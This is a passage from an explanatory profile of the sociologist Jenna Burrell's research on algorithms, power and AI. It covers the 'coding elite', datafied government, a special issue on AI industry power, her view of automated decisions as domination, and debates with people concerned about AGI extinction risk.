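AFOG also ran courses and public events. New America, a think tank in Washington, reported in a *Grantee Spotlight* profile that the group won a Network Challenge award in 2020. It described AFOG's work as a response to a shortage of researchers who could examine influential algorithms in the public interest.

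### The coding elite

In 2021 Burrell turned from how algorithms work to who benefits from them. She and Marion Fourcade, a Berkeley sociologist, surveyed the research on algorithms and society in *The Society of Algorithms*, published in the *Annual Review of Sociology*. They argued that a new occupational class, the "coding elite", had gained power through its technical control of digital production. This class also drew on the labour of marginalised or unpaid workers, whom they called the "cybertariat".

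The introduction to *The Society of Algorithms* defines these groups by their relation to data. The coding elite hold and control the data and the software. The cybertariat produce and refine the data that train the algorithms, and may end up automating their own jobs. For example, a worker who labels thousands of documents to train a model may lose that work once the model can sort them.

In the article, Burrell and Fourcade also saw "actuarial" reasoning increasingly dominate organisations' decisions in education, medicine, credit and criminal justice. This means judging a person by the records of others who seem similar. A lender who reasons this way may refuse careful borrowers because people with similar histories failed to repay. Such decisions can affect who gets ahead, and the people subject to them sometimes resist. Burrell and Fourcade also argued that algorithms were changing how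 people communicate and think, but warned against believing the wildest promises about AI.

In 2016 Burrell treated the inability to read code mainly as a gap in knowledge that education could narrow. By 2021 she was describing technical skill as part of what gives one class power over another, and coding lessons alone would not change who owns the data.

*How is digitization changing work?*, an essay by a colleague of Burrell and Fourcade, accepts that software has changed almost every kind of work. Even truck drivers now have sensors in their vehicles that let their bosses measure their performance. But the essay criticises Burrell and Fourcade, along with many journalists and social scientists, for jumping from such changes to the "mostly dystopian conclusion that coders rule us". Other scholars had already cited Burrell and Fourcade's article more than 500 times when the essay appeared.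 The criticism has some force, because programmers may have very little say in what their employers do with their code. Burrell and Fourcade partly avoid this problem by including control of data in their definition of the "coding elite", but the name obscures that part of the definition.

### Prineville and the second book

Burrell was also studying the places that house the internet's equipment, including Prineville, a small town in central Oregon. Facebook announced in 2010 that it would build a data centre there, a building full of computers that store and process data for its services. In 2020 she published "On Half-Built Assemblages: Waiting for a Data Center in Prineville, Oregon" in the journal *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society*. As the title suggests, she was interested in the period when a town has to plan around a project that isn't finished.

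Unlike the café customers in Accra, who used the internet intensively but were far from the companies that ran it, people in Prineville lived near one of those companies' main facilities. Burrell was also studying rural internet access at the time, and living near the equipment doesn't guarantee a good connection at home.

Prineville fitted the subject of her planned second book. When the research network Platform Economies streamed a conversation with her and Fourcade in September 2021, its biography of her still listed that subject as her current research. The book does not appear to have been published. Her Data & Society profile lists only *Invisible Users* and no longer mentions rural infrastructure among her interests, so she may have set the project aside after becoming director of research. She has not publicly explained what happened to it.

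## What has she argued about AI and power?

Burrell argues that a few wealthy people in the technology industry have too much influence over AI, including over what researchers can publish about it. She also thinks automated decisions can wrong people even when they distribute benefits fairly, because people lose their say over their own lives. She prefers tools built for particular problems to machines meant to do everything, and she wants people outside the industry to help decide how society uses them. She made most of these arguments during her years at Data & Society and published them in 2024.

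### Governments and their data

One of Burrell's projects there was about the "datafied state", meaning government that relies on collecting data about people and processing it by computer. She organised small seminars, ran a series on research methods with Tamara K. Nopper and helped to plan three public events. The work led to *Keywords of the Datafied State* (Data & Society, 2024), an anthology she edited with Ranjit Singh and Patrick Davison. She and Singh wrote the introduction, and other writers contributed 15 entries on terms such as "automation" and "open data".

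The editors doubted that a word like "bureaucracy" had one correct definition, so they asked more than one team to define it. They also encouraged academics to write with people who had direct experience of the subject. Ludmila Costhek Abílio, a sociologist who studies motorcycle couriers in São Paulo, wrote her entry with Carolina Cruz of the Landless Workers' Movement. Burrell and Singh admitted they had less success recruiting public servants.

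In their introduction, Burrell and Singh point out that governments have always counted their people, and that "statistics" originally meant facts about a state. To explain what data systems change, they use the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state by its monopoly on legitimate force. If data systems add to that force, it matters whom a government uses them against. Burrell and Singh thought the extra force might be welcome if a government used it to restrain the technology industry. More often, they wrote, governments and companies work together to watch and control the population.

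Weber also described bureaucracy as a system of impersonal rules, which apply no matter which official is on duty. Burrell and Singh warned that a computer, which seems even more impersonal and therefore fairer, hides the human judgments that went into the program and may apply a rule so rigidly that the result is "nonsensical or even cruel".

They also wanted to know why people trust or doubt government data systems. Participants in Data & Society's March 2024 workshop on trust and technology later wrote the organization's anthology *Trust Issues* (2025). *Trust Issues* treats trust as a relationship that people build and contest, rather than a quantity that rises or falls. Data & Society lists the project on Burrell's profile, but her part in it is unclear. She was not one of the three speakers on the public panel, *What's Trust Got To Do With It?*, which Sareeta Amrute moderated.

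### The papers nobody would publish

Burrell's most direct work on the AI industry is *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday published on April 14, 2024. She edited it with Jacob Metcalf, who ran Data & Society's AI on the Ground programme. A few weeks later, Hendrix (2024) interviewed both editors and two contributors, Shazeda Ahmed and Émile Torres, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a Tech Policy Press podcast.

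Burrell said the issue began when a conference rejected a paper of hers but gave her useful reviews. She asked other researchers whether they also had unpublished papers about power in AI, and several did.

Metcalf said the editors asked authors for the comments their papers had received elsewhere. By his account, many earlier reviewers had in effect told authors not to name power, or complained that a paper was too negative about computing researchers or generalised too much about them. He and Burrell wanted a more supportive process, so the contributors reviewed one another's work.

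dblp's *First Monday, Volume 29* (2024) lists seven papers in the issue besides the introduction. Their subjects include robot rights, undersea cables in Africa and the difficulty of involving the public in designing very large AI systems.

In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) concluded from the collection that the power, wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" appear to limit what can be said in mainstream computer science publications. They added that the ability to shape discussion of the AI industry is itself a form of power, which researchers cannot name within computer science.

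The rejections are weak evidence for this. Burrell went looking for unpublished papers about power, so she was likely to find some, and conferences reject papers on every subject. A fair test would compare how reviewers treat critical and uncritical papers of similar quality. Contributors who shared a grievance were also less independent as reviewers than outsiders would have been.

Computing conferences have accepted some related arguments. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, a paper for a conference on AI and ethics, Maas argued that even some AI systems that seem innocent dominate citizens. A conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, accepted a paper that questions the basis of most research on fairness. Neither case settles the matter, because reviewers may accept a theory of power but object to a paper that names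 the people who fund their field.

Ahmed gave an example of how money might influence research without anyone censoring it. The FTX Future Fund, a charity set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching. She said some of them regarded this as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the donor's ideological aims.

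Metcalf has since extended the argument to the US government. In *Tech Power and the Crisis of Democracy*, Metcalf and Young (2025) argued that technology owners were using the Trump administration to impose their own ideas about society, and that excitement about AI gave them cover to dismantle public institutions. Burrell was not listed as a contributor to the series that the essay introduced.

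### Why a fair share is not enough

Burrell's own paper in the issue is "Automated decision-making as domination". She told Hendrix that she had presented an early version at a UCLA conference just before the pandemic, where many people were talking about algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat people and groups justly. They usually took fairness to mean distributing something, such as money or opportunity, so that everyone got a fair share. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, likewise found that most such research implicitly assumes a distributive idea of equality.

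One common test compares how often a system makes the same decision about different groups:

P(D = 1 | group A) = P(D = 1 | group B)

Here D is 1 if the system selects a person, and P is the probability that it does. If it selects 5% of people in group A, it should also select about 5% in group B. Other tests compare how often the system makes mistakes about each group.

A case from Chicago shows what these tests can miss. According to Just Tech's *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, Catalan-Ramirez was injured in a drive-by shooting in his neighbourhood, and his name then went into a predictive policing system. He had no criminal record and didn't know he was on the list. The police said the list was meant to improve support for the community, but they targeted the people on it.

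If the police had adjusted the system until it listed the same share of every racial group, it would have passed the test above, but Catalan-Ramirez would still have been on a secret list, with no chance to object. Burrell did not mention his case in the podcast, but it illustrates her concern. For her, "the essential question" was when it is acceptable for machines to replace human self-determination, and what people give up when they do.

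In her title, Burrell calls this wrong "domination". In political philosophy, people are dominated when others have power over their lives that they cannot control or contest. Maas defines it as "superior and arbitrary power". A standard example is a slave with a kind master, who may never interfere but could whenever he liked. The slave could not stop him, and so is dominated even if treated well. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the idea to advertising and social media, concludes that free people need ways to hold the powerful to account.

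Burrell said she had taken her criticism of fairness from philosophers, some of whom helped her. The political theorist Iris Marion Young made a well-known argument of this kind in 1990, objecting to treating justice as purely a matter of distribution. Young thought that who gets to make a decision matters as well as who benefits from it.

If injustice were only a matter of unequal shares, programmers might be able to fix it by adjusting the algorithm. Burrell's account gives other people something to do, before, during and after the design of a system. She suggested four main remedies:

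- **User research.** Designers should ask people what they need and why a technology does or doesn't work for them. Burrell came into the industry through this tradition, which taught her that ordinary people often understand these things better than technologists do.
- **Participation.** People whom a system affects should help to shape it, as they sometimes do with public policy. In Chicago, residents might have objected to listing someone because he had been shot.
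- **Human review.** Someone who objects to an automated decision should be able to have a person reconsider it. Burrell's example was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.
- **Bans.** Regulators can decide that a machine must not make certain decisions at all.

The European rule is narrower than her summary suggested. It covers decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects, and it has exceptions. Human review also does little for someone who, like Catalan-Ramirez, doesn't know that a system has singled him out. Her earlier work on opacity is relevant here too, because a reviewer who can't work out why a model selected someone may just accept the result.

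Officials can also dominate people without computers. A police force could keep a secret list on paper, and a loan officer can be as arbitrary as any program. Burrell cares most about whether people can influence and challenge a decision, and automation is only one thing that can prevent them. Fairness tests are still useful under her argument, since people may need them to discover that a system rejects one group more often than another. She said her aim was to broaden the discussion of justice.

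### AGI and the utopia she won't offer

Much of the podcast was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Several leading companies are trying to build it. Some researchers believe it poses an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's long-term prospects.

The speakers' arguments differed. Torres had written a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru about a group of ideologies they called TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, which favours using technology to transform human beings, and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Torres said these ideologies inspired the founders of leading AI companies, so the profit motive alone can't explain the race to build AGI. Torres also argued that many believers want "post-humans" to replace the human species,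 and would consider failure to achieve this an existential catastrophe.

Metcalf agreed and called the vision "anti-human". Ahmed objected that warnings about speculative dangers were using up time that officials could spend on problems with testable solutions.

Burrell was more restrained, and did not estimate the risk of extinction or accuse anyone of wanting it. When Hendrix asked whether another vision of the future could displace Silicon Valley's, she rejected the idea that critics needed one, saying "We're not playing that game." She proposed a return to ordinary engineering, in which people identify a problem in a particular field and build something to solve it. For example, a system that only diagnoses disease would be easier to understand and control than one meant to answer every question.

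She also argued that people didn't have to choose between accepting all technology and rejecting it. Companies often decide not to build things because they wouldn't be profitable, and governments license cars and regulate their safety. She thought some uses of AI could likewise be judged too dangerous to allow. In her experience, people often appealed to "optimism" to shut down this kind of discussion.

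She advised policymakers not to let technologists make all the decisions. Burrell, who has a computer science degree, accepted that AI is complicated but thought experts could use its difficulty as cover. She therefore thought policymakers should consult people with different backgrounds, incomes and kinds of expertise. If only people with technical degrees can regulate AI, she said, perhaps society shouldn't use it in so many areas.

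Burrell's case for specialised tools is stronger on control than on understanding. A narrow purpose makes a system easier to test, because developers know what counts as a correct answer, and it limits what the system can do if it fails. But a narrow system can still be hard to understand. In her 2016 article, Burrell couldn't explain in ordinary terms how her network worked, even though its only task was recognising digits.

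Some computer scientists share her preference. Newport argued in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that AI companies should concentrate on useful products "instead of summoning an AI messiah". He doubted they would, because he thought they were too committed to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### How people worried about extinction might answer

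The warning about extinction doesn't depend on accepting anyone's vision of utopia. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention* notes that several major companies have publicly said they intend to build superintelligence. A superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human values could cause human extinction. On this view, it makes little difference whether Burrell wants to debate the companies' vision, since they are trying to achieve it anyway.

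This is a serious problem for her position. Preferring modest tools may be a good reason to stop companies from building AGI, but it doesn't help anyone control a general system that already exists. Burrell could reply that her remedies include bans, and that many people who fear extinction also want governments to restrain the companies. The two sides disagree more about which dangers deserve attention first than about whether to set limits.

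Each also worries that the other is a distraction. Qureshi, writing on a forum for effective altruists, described a growing coalition against AI that includes labour unions, environmentalists and social conservatives. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this movement could distract from the biggest risks. Ahmed had earlier made nearly the opposite complaint, that AI safety was itself a distraction.

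The practical case for the specialised tools Burrell prefers also weakens as general-purpose models become able to do more specialist work. If a single model could both design new proteins and answer everyday questions, for example, there would be less reason to build a separate tool for each field.

Such a model wouldn't refute Burrell's claim that narrow tools are easier to control. If anything, its owners and regulators would have more uses to worry about. Its abilities also wouldn't determine who should decide how people use it.

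Some people who warn of existential risk have also opposed the leading AI companies' plans. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on such risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. People who fear extinction and people who run AI companies are evidently not a single group, whatever ideas they once shared, and this counts against any suggestion that warnings of extinction simply serve the companies' interests.

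The letter does little to weaken Torres's account of how the companies began, since people who start with the same beliefs can later disagree. It also doesn't test Burrell and Metcalf's claim about academic publishing, because a public letter doesn't have to pass peer review. Burrell's advice to policymakers arguably looks stronger, since even the experts who take the risk of extinction seriously disagree about how fast to proceed.

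### Language models and culture

Burrell returned to the question of what to automate on May 27, 2025, in a keynote at the University of Tokyo. The keynote's title begins with "How the machine thinks", a phrase from her 2016 article, according to the event programme, ADM+S's *Inter-Asia Perspectives on Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2025). ADM+S is an Australian research centre that studies automated decisions.

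Her new subject was large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text. She planned to use examples from West Africa and Japan to ask which tasks people can safely automate, and whether a computer will ever understand cultural context. She also asked how well people need to understand an algorithm before they can criticise it. A commercial language model is much harder to analyse than the small programs in her 2016 article.

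The models could help people who don't share a language talk to each other, but Burrell also raised the possibility that they would undermine efforts to preserve languages and cultures. The programme only summarises the keynote and doesn't include her answers. The keynote is her latest known public statement on AI.
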